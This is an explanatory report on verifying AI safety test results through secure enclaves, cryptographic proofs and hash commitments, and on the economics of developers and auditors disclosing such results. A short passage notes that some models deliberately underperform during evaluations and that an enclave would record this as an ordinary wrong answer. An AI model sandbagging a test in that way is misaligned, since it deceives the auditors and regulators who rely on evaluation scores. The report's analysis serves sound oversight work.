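The pilot fell short of the design because some of the code was neither inspected nor checked against the agreed list. To run the model using only open-source components, Google would have had to rewrite parts of its software, and the partners decided that this was too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this and had to trust that nothing in the uninspected code would send its prompts out.

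The second weakness was that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, when Google had also built the model and operated the machine. A fault in those services, or dishonesty by Google in running them, could have misled AVERI even if the chip's manufacturer had done nothing wrong. The operating system's source code was open, and outsiders had validated the process for building it, but each build used a private signing key, so nobody else could produce an identical copy and compare hashes. In the design that Trask and colleagues describe, each side checks the chip's signature itself and needs no central service. Using another company's cloud, with AVERI checking the signatures itself, would have removed much of the dependence on Google.

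Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and the others work for its partners. They are open about these weaknesses, but the report is the participants' own account.

They also call Flash-Lite "frontier-class", which is an overstatement, because Google had released it more than a year earlier as the fastest and cheapest model in its family. The largest models need many chips working together, and the partners plan to protect a whole cluster next.

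The pilot was still a clear advance on a 2024 trial by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenMined. That trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. According to MINT Research, the transfer and computation took just over a minute. The trial showed that the software worked across two organisations, but neither had anything secret to protect.

### Attestable Audits: tying a score to a model

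In AVERI's test, people graded the answers outside the enclave, so the attestation could not cover the grades. A regulator would have had to take AVERI's word for any score. Schnabl and colleagues propose grading the answers inside the enclave, which works if a program can grade them.

In their design, the auditor and the regulator first agree on the test code and questions. The developer and the auditor each upload their encrypted material, and the enclave hashes the model, the code and the questions. It then runs the test, produces a single overall result and signs a statement linking the result to those three hashes. The statement goes into a public log.

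The developer can later serve the same model to customers from an enclave. The enclave first checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log. It then signs each answer together with the prompt, the hash and the test result, so a customer can show that the answer came from the model the auditor tested.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to GPUs, the specialised chips that normally run AI models. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and compressed it by storing each weight in four bits instead of 16. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the enclave with an ordinary machine that had the same number of processor cores, and with a GPU running the uncompressed model.

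| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU is for the ordinary processor. By the same measurements, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. If each of the auditor's 400 tasks used 4,096 tokens, the enclave would need about ten days and $95, and the GPU a little over two hours and $2. Most of this gap exists because the enclave had no GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expected protected GPUs to cut the overhead to as little as five times.

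The loss of accuracy may matter more to a regulator. The compressed model scored 7.5 points lower than the full one, partly because it also worked with less text at a time. A similar loss on a test of dangerous skills could lower a model's score from 55% to below the 50% threshold. In one step of the protocol, an enclave compresses the model and signs a statement that the small version came from the large one, but this does not show that the two perform equally well.

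### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers used in it. The proof relies on mathematics, so the recipient does not have to trust a chip manufacturer. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) used such proofs to show that a model with private weights had reached a stated score on public questions.

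Whoever produces the proof has to run the calculation, which requires both the weights and the questions, so if the developer produces it, the developer sees the test. A proof can replace the chip's signature as evidence of the score, but the auditor still needs an enclave or a trusted host to keep its questions secret.

The other obstacle has been the time it takes to produce a proof. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token to prove the output of Llama 2 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters (weights). At that rate, the auditor's 400 tasks of 4,096 tokens would take about 137 years. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that even the much smaller GPT-2 took 104 seconds for 16 tokens on an ordinary processor. Checking a proof is much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that another system, zkLLM,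 takes 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama 2 7B and 2.4 seconds to check it. The paper's own method is much faster, but it reveals some of the model's weights to the checker.

The newest systems cost far less. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on a single GPU, for 6.4 cents. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. At 4,096 tokens each, the 400 tasks would take a little over ten hours and cost about $26. However, Solberg's longest proofs cover 16,384 tokens, and a hacking task that runs for hours could need far more.

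Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, however. Each one reveals a little of the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would expose a closed model's weights. An auditor with 400 tasks would reach that number in 50 full tests. The proofs also describe a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, rather than the original. In one comparison, this version's top-ranked next token matched the original's 86% of the time. The whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on a general knowledge exam and a mathematics test. That is close enough for most purposes, but not when a model's score is within two points of a threshold.

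Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, whose system competes with it, FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second on one H100 for a model with 400 billion parameters, about 16 billion of which are used for each token. By default, each proof checks only one token of the model's output, but a test score depends on whole answers. An optional setting checks every token to a looser standard.

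### Hashmarks and the guessing problem

Some tests have answers that are dangerous to publish. *Hashmarks*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how an auditor could turn what several experts each know about a risky line of research into a test without spreading that knowledge. The auditor publishes the questions but replaces each correct answer with its hash, from which nobody can calculate the answer. A developer can then put the questions to its model, hash the model's answers and count the matches.

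Short answers are easy to guess, however. If the answer is a four-digit number, an attacker can hash all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matches. Even with a deliberately slow hash function that takes a second per guess, this would take less than three hours. If the answer is one of 100,000 known chemicals, the search would take about 28 hours on one machine and far less on many. Mixing the text of the question into each hash stops an attacker from using one precomputed list for the whole test, but the attacker can still work through the questions one at a time.

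Longer answers are harder to guess but also harder to mark. "Three hours at 40 degrees" and "3 hours at 40°C" mean the same thing but have unrelated hashes, so a correct model would lose marks unless the question fixed the exact form of the answer. On a test of dangerous skills, those lost marks would make the model look safer than it is. The developer also sees all the questions and can train the model to refuse them. Hashmarks are useful for sharing a hazardous test without revealing the answers, but a regulator could not base a threshold on them.

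### Sending the regulator only "below 50%"

Hashes are more useful for showing that an auditor has not changed its test. In the running example, the model solved 180 of the auditor's 400 tasks, and the regulator wants to know only whether the model's score is below the 50% threshold. Before the test, the auditor adds a long random string to each task and its answer and hashes each of the 400 packages. It then hashes these hashes together in pairs and repeats the process until a single hash remains. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree, and the final hash is a commitment to the whole test set.

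The auditor gives the commitment to the regulator. The random strings make guessing hopeless, so the commitment reveals nothing about the tasks, and the auditor cannot change a single task later without producing a different hash. The enclave checks that the tasks it receives match the commitment, runs them, marks the answers and signs a message with five parts:

- the words "below 50%";
- the commitment to the test set;
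- the hash of the model's weights;
- the hash of the code that ran and marked the test;
- a random number from the regulator, which shows that the message is new.

The regulator never sees the weights or the figure of 180, and it sees no tasks unless it asks to inspect some. In that case, it can choose 20 at random after the test. The auditor shows it those 20 tasks with their random strings and nine other hashes for each, so the regulator can confirm that they belong to the committed set. The other 380 stay secret.

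The drawback of sending so little is that a model that solved 199 tasks would get the same message as one that solved 20. The parties could instead program the enclave to sign only if the whole 95% interval lies below 50%. A model could then solve at most 180 tasks and still pass, and one with a true rate of 52% would pass by luck only about 0.3% of the time, down from about 20%. But a model with a true rate of 45% would fail almost half the time, so a regulator that wanted to be both strict and fair would need more tasks.

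A single message also cannot show how many other versions the developer tried, because each enclave starts with no record of earlier runs. The auditor can supply that number, since no run starts without its approval.

A public commitment would have helped in the 2026 pilot. The pilot's technical report refers to version 1.0 of AILuminate in one place and to the hazard definitions of version 1.4 in another. Separate published hashes for the prompts and the marking rules would have identified exactly what AVERI used.

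### What the signature leaves unproven

The signature does not show that the test is valid. The enclave would also sign a "below 50%" result if the answer key were wrong or the tasks measured general knowledge instead of hacking skill. The commitment fixes which tasks the auditor used, but a specialist still has to inspect them.

The message also does not show that the developer has released the tested model. It contains the hash of the tested weights, and even a small amount of further training produces a different hash. The regulator therefore needs evidence that the public service runs the same weights. Schnabl and colleagues propose customer-facing enclaves that would provide this evidence, but the developer would have to run its whole service in them. Solberg describes a cheaper statistical check called TOPLOC, but it requires a copy of the model, which a regulator usually lacks. The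 same weights can also be more dangerous with different instructions or tools, or with weaker safeguards, so the hash would have to cover these too.

Finally, the model may not have shown its full ability. Schnabl and colleagues note that some models underperform on purpose during evaluations, and an enclave would record a deliberate failure as an ordinary wrong answer. An auditor can look for hidden ability by rewording tasks, giving the model better tools or training it further. In a double-blind run, the developer must approve any new code this requires, and code review was already one of the main bottlenecks in the pilot.

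The 2026 pilot tested only prompts and answers, and looking inside the model might reveal more. According to *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025), outside assessors usually see only a model's inputs and outputs. Trask and colleagues list several tests that need direct access to the weights, including probes of the model's internal activity as it answers. An enclave could in principle run these tests without releasing the weights, but the developer would have to agree to disclose results that reveal more about the model than a score does.

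## How competitors affect what a developer tells the regulator

A developer cannot easily fake an attested score, but it can still withhold it. Its choice depends on what the regulator would conclude from silence and on who else would learn the result. Economists have long studied how companies make the same choice about what to tell investors, and simple arithmetic is enough to adapt their models to a safety test.

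### Why silence looks like bad news

Suppose a model's safety is scored from 0 to 1. The score could be the share of the auditor's 400 dangerous tasks that the model fails, so the model that solved 180 of them would score 0.55. Before hearing anything, the regulator considers every score equally likely. Each developer knows its own model's score and can prove it at no cost. It wants the regulator's estimate to be as high as possible, because the regulator requires fewer safeguards for a model that looks safer.

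If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and every developer kept quiet, the regulator could only estimate each model's score at the average, 0.5. A developer with a score of 0.9 would gain by proving it, and so would every other developer above 0.5. The developers still silent would then all have scores between 0 and 0.5, so the regulator would lower its estimate of them to 0.25. Now a developer at 0.4 would also gain by disclosing. The estimate halves each round, reaching about 0.03 after four, and settles only at zero, when every developer with a score above zero has disclosed it. A developer that expects others to reason this way will disclose at once.

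Economists call this unravelling. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001), a survey of the field, traces it to papers about sellers who know more than buyers, published by Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and Paul Milgrom in 1980 and 1981. If unravelling worked perfectly, a regulator would need a way to check what developers chose to show, but would not need a disclosure law.

The same reasoning applies to vague statements. In some of the models that Verrecchia surveys, a manager can be vague but cannot lie, and investors assume the lowest value that fits the statement. A regulator reasoning this way would treat a model certified as "below 50%" as if it had solved 199 of the 400 tasks. A developer whose model had solved only 20 would therefore disclose the exact number. The regulator should not assume the worst if both sides fixed the form of the message before the test, because the developer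 could not have chosen that form to hide a bad score.

### Pass marks and prices

An investor pays more for each extra point of quality, while a regulator often asks only whether a model passes. This difference can prevent unravelling even when disclosure is free. Suppose the regulator wants a safety of at least 0.3 and approves any model whose expected safety meets that threshold. If every developer is silent, the expected safety is 0.5, so the regulator approves them all. A developer at 0.9 then gains nothing by disclosing, a developer at 0.1 would be rejected if it disclosed, and 30% of the approved models are below the threshold.

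The regulator can get a much better outcome by announcing that it will block every model without a verified result. Each developer above 0.3 will then disclose, provided that releasing the model is worth more than the cost of disclosure. Those that stay silent are all below 0.3, so blocking their models is the right decision. Investors can penalise silence by offering a lower price, but a regulator needs the legal power to block a model it knows nothing about, and developers must believe it would use that power.

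Insurers and business customers behave more like investors. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) values an investment in AI as E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) its standard deviation and λ the buyer's aversion to risk. With an expected return of 10, a standard deviation of 8 and λ at 0.5, the investment is worth 6. If a verified test halved the standard deviation, the investment would be worth 8, and the developer could charge up to 2 more.

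Moreira Tomei and colleagues argue that standardised disclosures could give developers strong incentives to be safe, though they do not claim that markets alone would protect the public. The argument is strongest for risks that the buyer bears. A bank will pay for evidence that a model rarely makes costly mistakes with its accounts, but it gains little from evidence that the model cannot help a stranger build a weapon.

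The price models are still useful when a regulator's demands rise gradually as safety falls, for example by one more safeguard for each step down. The calculations below assume this kind of regulator unless they include a pass mark.

### What a fixed cost does

Disclosure also has a proprietary cost, the loss a developer suffers when competitors learn from what it discloses. In 1983 Verrecchia added a fixed cost of this kind to the unravelling model and found that some firms would stay silent even though investors interpreted their silence correctly.

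For simplicity, suppose safety is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Let c be the cost, measured on the same scale as the regulator's estimate, and let t be the score at which a developer is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent.

1. Disclosing gives this developer an estimate of t, less the cost, or t − c.
2. The silent developers are spread evenly between 0 and t, so the regulator puts each of them at t/2.
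3. Setting t − c equal to t/2 gives t = 2c.

With c = 0.2, the lowest 40% of developers stay silent, and the regulator rates each of them 0.2. A developer at 0.5 discloses because it nets 0.3, more than the 0.2 it would get by staying silent. A developer at 0.3 would net only 0.1 by disclosing, so it stays silent. If c reaches 0.5, nobody discloses.

The regulator is right on average about the models whose developers stay silent, but it cannot tell a model at 0.05 from one at 0.39. These are the least safe models, which the regulator most needs to tell apart.

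A confidential channel reduces the expected cost of disclosure. If the developer tells only the regulator, and the result has a 10% chance of reaching competitors, the expected cost is 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02. The threshold falls to 0.04, so only developers with results in the lowest 4% stay silent. An enclave or a legal duty of secrecy helps here mainly by lowering the chance of a leak.

This figure assumes that a leak causes a loss of 0.2 whatever the score, and that the developer cares only about the average loss. It also assumes that the regulator gives a private result as much weight as a public one, and that competitors learn nothing from the filing itself. The calculation treats the regulator as a single possible source of leaks. If ten agencies and contractors received the result, each with an independent 10% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 65%. The expected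 loss would rise to 0.13 and the silent share to 26%.

The size of the effect also depends on how the payoff rises with the score. In the survey's version of the model, a firm's revenue rises with the square of how good its news is, so most firms' revenues are bunched at the low end. On a scale from 0 to 1, the condition becomes t² − c = t²/3, because the average of the squares between 0 and t is t²/3. At a cost of 0.2, 55% of developers withhold their results, and at a cost of 0.02, 17% do. Confidentiality still helps a great deal, but the fall from 40% to 4% depends on the simplest possible assumptions.

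### Noisy tests and costs that vary

A more accurate test may lead more developers to disclose their results. According to Richardson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001), Verrecchia showed in 1990 that more precise information lowers the threshold for disclosure, because withholding it harms the firm more. In the safety example, suppose the test is so noisy that the regulator moves its estimate only 80% of the way from the average towards a disclosed score. The gain from disclosing shrinks by a fifth, the threshold rises from 2c to 2c/0.8, and a cost of 0.2 keeps 50% of developers from disclosing instead of 40%. That would be another reason for an auditor to use 400 tasks rather than 100. But the theory is unsettled. Verrecchia's survey cites later models by Penno and by Dye that predict the opposite, and he describes the link between assumptions and predictions as fragile.

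The cost may also depend on the result, and if better results cost more to disclose, unravelling can return. Suppose the cost is 0.3 times the score. A developer whose score equals the threshold t would keep 0.7t by disclosing but only 0.5t by staying silent, so no threshold above zero is stable and everyone discloses. Verrecchia also finds full disclosure in a model where the cost comes from a rival that reacts to the news. The informed firm would like to hide high demand from its rival, but it discloses everything because both the rival and the investors take silence to mean low demand.

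A test of dangerous skills probably works the other way. A model that solves many hacking tasks is less safe, but it is also likely to be good at programming, which is what competitors want to know. Suppose the cost is 0.4 × (1 − x), where x is the safety score, so that it still averages 0.2. The threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.44, and the developers with the worst results now also face the highest cost of revealing them. Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor (2020), in *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined*, study a related case, in which firms that know more than investors also face higher disclosure costs. They point out that traditional models treated the two as independent.

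Before they know their results, developers would prefer that nobody disclose. The regulator's estimates average 0.5 regardless of who discloses, so disclosure only moves approval from one developer to another, while each developer that discloses bears the cost. At c = 0.2, 60% disclose and the average loss is 0.12. With the confidential channel, 96% disclose but the average loss is only 0.02. Verrecchia notes more generally that firms often do better by committing in advance not to disclose, or even not to learn the result, than by deciding after they know it. This is a reason to expect developers to prefer confidential reporting to public reporting, and no reporting to either. The calculation leaves out what the public gains when a regulator can tell a safe model from an unsafe one.

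### When the regulator does not know whether a test took place

Unravelling also requires the regulator to know that a result exists. In 1985 the accounting researcher Ronald Dye studied firms that might have nothing to disclose. Investors can't tell an uninformed firm from one hiding bad news, so they don't assume the worst when a firm is silent.

Let q be the probability that a developer has tested its model, and suppose disclosure is free. The silent developers are of two kinds. A share 1 − q of all developers have no result, and their models have an average safety of 0.5. A further share qt have tested and scored below the threshold, and their average is t/2. The regulator's estimate for a silent developer is therefore

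[(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / [(1 − q) + qt].

A developer at the threshold is indifferent when this equals t, which gives t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)). With q = 0.9, the threshold is 0.24. Even though the regulator is 90% sure that any given developer has run the test, about a quarter of those that have can hide behind the few that haven't. (Verrecchia's survey uses a simpler formula that keeps the odds at 90 to 10 after a developer has stayed silent. That would give a threshold of only 0.09, but it ignores the fact that untested developers are always silent and tested ones usually are not.)

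Combining this doubt with the proprietary cost gives the following shares of tested developers that stay silent:

| | Regulator certain that a test took place | Regulator 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure, cost 0.2 | 40% | 49% |
| Confidential disclosure, expected cost 0.02 | 4% | 26% |
| No cost | 0% | 24% |

Confidentiality alone thus leaves a large gap in disclosure. Once the channel is reasonably secure, removing the doubt about whether a test exists increases disclosure far more than securing the channel further. Scale AI's arrangement leaves this doubt in place, because the developer decides whether the US institute sees the result.

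An auditor could tell the regulator which version of a model it had tested and when, without giving the score. This would remove most of the regulator's doubt about whether the developer has results to disclose. Competitors would learn little from such a notice, though they might infer that a release was near. Developers' own tests are harder to register because no outsider takes part in them. The regulator could ask a senior executive to certify a complete list of these tests and penalise false statements, but it would still need occasional inspections to find missing entries.

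### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

An obvious response is a law requiring developers to report every result they have. In 1985, the economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite studied how such a law would affect a firm that has not yet decided whether to test its product's quality.

The safety example shows how the duty can backfire. Suppose there is no duty, and the regulator assumes that a silent developer has not tested and so rates its model at 0.5. A developer that tests can disclose scores above 0.5, which average 0.75, and hide the rest, for which it still gets 0.5. This gives it 0.625 on average, against 0.5 without testing, so it will test unless testing costs more than 0.125. But if testing is cheap, the regulator will realise that nearly every developer tests. It will then take silence as a sign of a low score, and unravelling begins.

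Now suppose the law requires developers to report every result. A developer that tests must report low scores as well as high ones, so it gets 0.5 on average, the same as if it had not tested. Even a small cost can then deter it from testing. The regulator also no longer has reason to be suspicious when a developer reports nothing, because a law-abiding developer that reports no result has none. With a pass mark of 0.3, the incentive not to test is stronger, because the regulator would approve an untested model based on the 0.5 average, while a tested model has a 30% chance of failing.

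The regulator can avoid this by requiring developers to run the test as well as report the result, or by refusing to approve untested models. It would have to specify the tasks, the model version and the minimum testing time, because a developer that expects an unfavorable result could otherwise satisfy the rule with a weak test.

How much a duty to disclose deters testing depends on why developers test. They need to know how well a model writes software in order to sell it, so the duty is unlikely to stop them from testing that. A test of whether the model could help someone make a pathogen has little commercial use. A duty to disclose is therefore most likely to discourage the tests that matter most to a safety regulator.

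### Convincing one audience while another listens

A developer might tell a regulator more than a score. To show that a safeguard works, it may have to explain how, and a competitor who reads the explanation can copy the safeguard. *Innovation and Communication* (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1983) studies this problem in companies racing to develop an innovation. A company wants outsiders to know how good its prospects are, but it can convince them only through signals that also help its competitors. In the 1980 version of the paper, the company is issuing new shares to pay for an investment.

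A developer doesn't have to reveal everything to prove its strength. In a simplified example, investors know that a strong developer has six unpublished training methods and a weak one has two. The strong developer can prove it is strong by showing three methods, because the weak one has only two. Competitors learn those three, and the other three stay secret. The strong developer will accept this if it values better terms from investors more than the head start it gives up.

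A developer seeking approval faces the same choice, but a regulator, unlike an investor, can demand the information, punish anyone who leaks it, and send an auditor to inspect a safeguard that the developer never has to describe in public. The regulator may also welcome some copying, because the public is safer when competitors adopt a developer's safeguard, even though the developer loses an advantage. Copying a method that makes models more capable does not make the public safer, so a regulator has a stronger case for publishing safeguards than for publishing training methods.

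*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies cheap talk, meaning claims that cost nothing to make and that nobody can check. A developer's statement that it has no stronger model in-house is usually cheap talk, while an attested score is not. In the paper's model, a speaker knows which of two situations is true and addresses two audiences, either separately or together. Each audience then chooses one of two actions. The speaker is honest if, in both situations, it does at least as well when the audience believes the truth as when the audience believes the opposite.

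Suppose a model is either capable, and therefore dangerous, or weak. The invented numbers below show how much the developer gains or loses if an audience believes the truth about the model rather than the opposite.

| | Model is capable | Model is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | +6 | −2 |
| Regulator | −4 | +4 |
| Both together | +2 | +2 |

In private, a developer with a weak model would tell customers that the model was capable, and a developer with a capable model would tell the regulator that it was weak, so neither audience can believe what it hears. In public, however, the developer gains 2 from telling the truth in either situation, because overstating the model's capability brings safeguards and understating it loses sales. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Their example is a firm that wants a high bond rating from one audience and low wage demands from another.

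Mutual discipline depends on fairly specific payoffs. A developer loses only 2 by admitting to customers that its model is weak, because they would soon find out anyway. If they never found out, the loss would be 6, and a developer with a weak model would overstate its capability in public too. If safeguards cost 8 instead of 4, a developer with a capable model would publicly understate its capability.

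The developer may also prefer to say nothing. If customers buy and the regulator approves unless they hear otherwise, a developer's payoff from silence is 6 with a capable model and 4 with a weak one, while its payoff from public honesty is 2 in either case. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss who keeps both candidates for a promotion by not saying which of them will get it. A regulator could change this incentive by withholding approval until the developer makes a public statement.

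Competitors can have the opposite effect and make public statements less honest. Suppose penalties for lying mean that a developer gains 3 by telling the regulator the truth, whichever kind of model it has. If the developer would lose 5 when competitors learn that its model is capable, it is honest in private but not in public. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and it is the best argument in their paper for a confidential channel. With a gain of 6 instead of 3, the developer would also be honest in public about a capable model.

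Farrell and Gibbons also prove that, when there are only two types of speaker, a speaker who would be honest with each audience in private will be honest with both in public, though the reverse does not hold. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, added a third type and found cases in which information passes in private but no public statement is credible. Since a real model can be dangerous in some respects and harmless in others, a regulator should not assume that a developer it trusts in private will be equally frank in public.

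The basic idea has some laboratory support from *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, in which Battaglini and Makarov report an experiment with one speaker and several listeners. Speakers passed on more information when the theory predicted that honesty was possible, and adding a listener changed what they told the others. The subjects had far less at stake than AI developers do, so the experiment is better evidence about the direction of the effect than about its size.

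### Pooling results through an intermediary

A regulator or industry body might offer to collect results from several developers, add noise to hide the details, and give each developer a summary. *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition* (Liu and Rahimian, 2026) examines a scheme of this kind for companies that each have some private information about future demand. A platform adds random noise to each company's report, combines the reports, and sends the combined estimate only to companies that contributed.

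If there are only two companies, they won't join the scheme however much noise is added. More noise means that each company gives less away, but it also gets less in return, and the harm from helping a competitor always outweighs the value of the summary. The scheme can work if the platform has good information of its own to add, or if there are many companies, since a company that stays out loses access to everything the others contributed.

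There are few AI developers, so the result for two companies is a useful warning, although it concerns demand forecasts rather than safety. A testing institute that has run its own evaluations would have more to offer developers than a body that only passed on their reports. The difficulty does not arise if the regulator keeps each developer's results to itself, because competitors then get no summary.

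### What competitors can learn, and when to believe a claim of secrecy

All these models leave the size of the proprietary cost, c, open. Some evidence suggests that the cost is real in ordinary business. *The Impact of Financial Disclosure on Firm Innovation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) summarises research which finds that disclosure rules change companies' incentives to innovate when competitors can learn from the accounts, and reports that this agrees with recent empirical studies. But accounts and safety evaluations reveal different things, so this evidence does not give a value of c for AI.

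How much a disclosure helps competitors probably depends more on the kind of information than on whether it comes from an evaluation. From a score of 45%, a competitor can learn roughly how capable a model is but little about how to build one, which a full audit report could reveal. Keeping the score secret also protects very little once the model is on sale, because competitors can pay to use it and run their own tests. Verrecchia notes that proprietary costs can fall over time, and this favours publishing some results late over never publishing them.

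It is unclear whether stronger competition makes companies more secretive. According to Verrecchia, models of a newcomer deciding whether to enter a market have predicted more disclosure as competition grows, while models of companies already in the market have predicted less. A regulator therefore cannot take a developer's word that a crowded market justifies more secrecy.

Critics of confidentiality object that a developer can call a bad result a trade secret. The fixed-cost model suggests that this is a serious problem even when developers are honest. A developer with a score of 0.3 that cites competition as its reason for silence is telling the truth, since it would disclose if disclosure were free. But it would also have disclosed at the same cost if its score had been 0.6, so its silence is still evidence of a poor result.

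Accepting such claims at face value makes the problem worse. Suppose the regulator assigns the average score of 0.5 to every developer that cites secrecy. With a disclosure cost of 0.2, only developers above 0.7 will disclose. The share of developers that stay silent rises from 40% to 70%, and their true average is 0.35. The regulator overestimates their safety and loses the results of developers between 0.4 and 0.7, which would otherwise have disclosed them.

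A claim of secrecy better justifies keeping a result from the public than from the regulator. If the developer can file in confidence at an expected loss of 0.02, competition explains silence only for scores below 0.04. A developer that still refuses to file is probably worried about the regulator's reaction or doubts that the regulator can keep a secret. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor state whether redactions are reasonable, which deals with what remains hidden from the public but depends on the auditor's willingness to object.

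The regulator can also ask developers to say before the test which items they will withhold and for how long. They can do this because the harm from revealing a score to competitors is partly predictable. If a developer agrees to publish a score and then asks to keep it secret once the score is known, the regulator has good reason to suspect the result. A developer may have a fair idea of the score from its own earlier tests, so it should commit before running those as well.

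## How much an auditor chooses to reveal

A developer that decides to disclose a result usually does so through an auditor, which then chooses how much to reveal. The auditor can report an exact score, a grade, or only the fact that it examined the model. An auditor that wants to earn as much as possible will choose differently from one that wants to inform the public. Economists call such an organisation a certifier, a kind of information intermediary that learns what one side knows and decides what to pass on to another. The models below assume that the certifier never lies. The section after next covers bribes and the incentive to win repeat business.

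### What a monopoly auditor would sell

*Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a certifier without competitors. The certifier announces a fee and a rule for what it will reveal. Firms that know their own quality then decide whether to pay.

The safety scale from 0 to 1 can represent quality. Suppose all scores are equally likely, testing costs the auditor nothing, and a developer's payoff is the regulator's estimate of its model's safety minus the auditor's fee.

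If the auditor reveals exact scores for a fee P, the fee works like the fixed disclosure cost in the previous section, and only developers with scores above 2P buy. A share 1 − 2P of developers therefore buy, and the auditor earns P(1 − 2P) per developer in the market. The best fee for the auditor is 1/4, at which half the developers buy and the auditor earns 1/8.

Now suppose the auditor reveals only that a developer has a certificate. If every developer buys one, the regulator's best estimate for each model is the average, 1/2. If the regulator also assumes the worst about any model without a certificate, an uncertified developer gets zero. Each developer will therefore pay up to 1/2, and the auditor earns 1/2, four times as much as before. The regulator learns nothing, and the developers pay 1/2 in fees for the same estimate they would have had for free without the auditor.

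If the auditor sets a pass mark, m, it earns more when m is low. If every developer above m buys, the certified models average (1 + m)/2 and the others m/2, so the certificate is worth 1/2 whatever the pass mark. With a pass mark of 0.5, the auditor sells to half the market and earns 0.25. With a pass mark of 0.01, it sells to 99% and earns 0.495. This fits Lizzeri's more general finding that a monopolist does best to reveal only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard.

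The result is fragile because the certificate is worth 1/2 only if nearly every developer who qualifies has one. If the pass mark is 0.01 and one in ten qualifying developers goes without a certificate, the average safety of uncertified models rises to about 0.46, and the certificate is worth less than 0.05. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026), a theory paper about a certifier that charges every firm the same fee, runs into a similar problem, because the certifier's income depends on which of several self-consistent outcomes the market reaches.

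A regulator could remove this fragility by accident. If it blocks every model without a certificate, the certificate is worth as much as the right to release the model, even if it contains no information. A law that required "an audit" without saying what the auditor must report would give a lone auditor the captive market it needs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper about placing evaluators inside AI companies, includes a public statement that a review took place among its disclosure options, but notes that such a statement gives outsiders no information about what the evaluator found.

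### What competition restores

A second auditor can break the monopoly by offering more detail. If it sells exact scores for 0.1, a developer with a score of 0.9 keeps 0.8, while the first auditor's certificate leaves it with nothing. If the first auditor responds by giving its certificate away, the threshold is again twice the second auditor's fee, so the 80% of developers above 0.2 still pay for an exact score. As competition pushes that fee towards zero, the share of developers with uninformative certificates also falls towards zero. Lizzeri shows that competition among certifiers can lead to full revelation, and this example illustrates one way that could happen.

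However, fees cannot stay below the cost of an audit. If a proper audit costs 0.1, a fifth of the market still chooses the free certificate. The argument also depends on auditors competing by offering better information. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors competing for contracts from the companies they evaluate may drift into "rubber stamping" instead. And since only a few dozen organisations test AI models, a developer that needs a specialist in an area such as biological weapons may have very little choice of auditor.

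### Why developers would choose a pass/fail test

In Lizzeri's model the certifier designs the test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) mostly studies sellers who choose their own tests. The seller does not know its product's quality beforehand and picks a test in private. The test sometimes produces no usable result, so a seller with a bad result can claim to have none. Buyers find out which test the seller took only if the seller discloses the result.

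Because buyers allow for hidden bad news, the average price sellers receive equals the average value of their products, whichever test buyers expect them to take. But a seller can gain by secretly switching tests. Suppose buyers expect sellers to use test A and value a silent seller's product at 0.30. Test B is better at exposing weak products, so buyers would value a silent seller's product at only 0.24 if they knew the seller had used B. A seller that secretly switches to B still receives 0.30 when it stays silent, because buyers don't know it switched. The market therefore settles only when sellers use the test that gives a silent seller's product the lowest expected value. DeMarzo and colleagues call this the minimum principle.

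By this principle, a test is more valuable if it is reliable and accurate about weak products, but not if it gives more detail about strong ones. Suppose a safety test has a 10% chance of producing no result. If it gives exact scores, developers disclose those above 0.24 and the regulator rates silent developers at 0.24. This is the same threshold as in the earlier case, where the regulator was 90% sure that a test took place. A pass/fail test with a pass mark of 0.24 would leave the same developers silent. Developers would gain nothing on average from exact scores, so they would choose the pass/fail test if it were even slightly cheaper or more reliable.

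They would also choose too low a pass mark. Say the regulator wants to minimise the average squared gap between its estimate and a model's true safety. The best pass mark then lies halfway between the average safety of models that pass and the average of the rest, which in this example is 0.54. With no information at all, the squared error would be 0.083. The three tests compare as follows:

| Test | Average squared error |
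|---|---|
| Pass/fail at 0.24, the developers' choice | 0.052 |
| Pass/fail at 0.54, the regulator's choice | 0.032 |
| Exact scores, disclosed above 0.24 | 0.019 |

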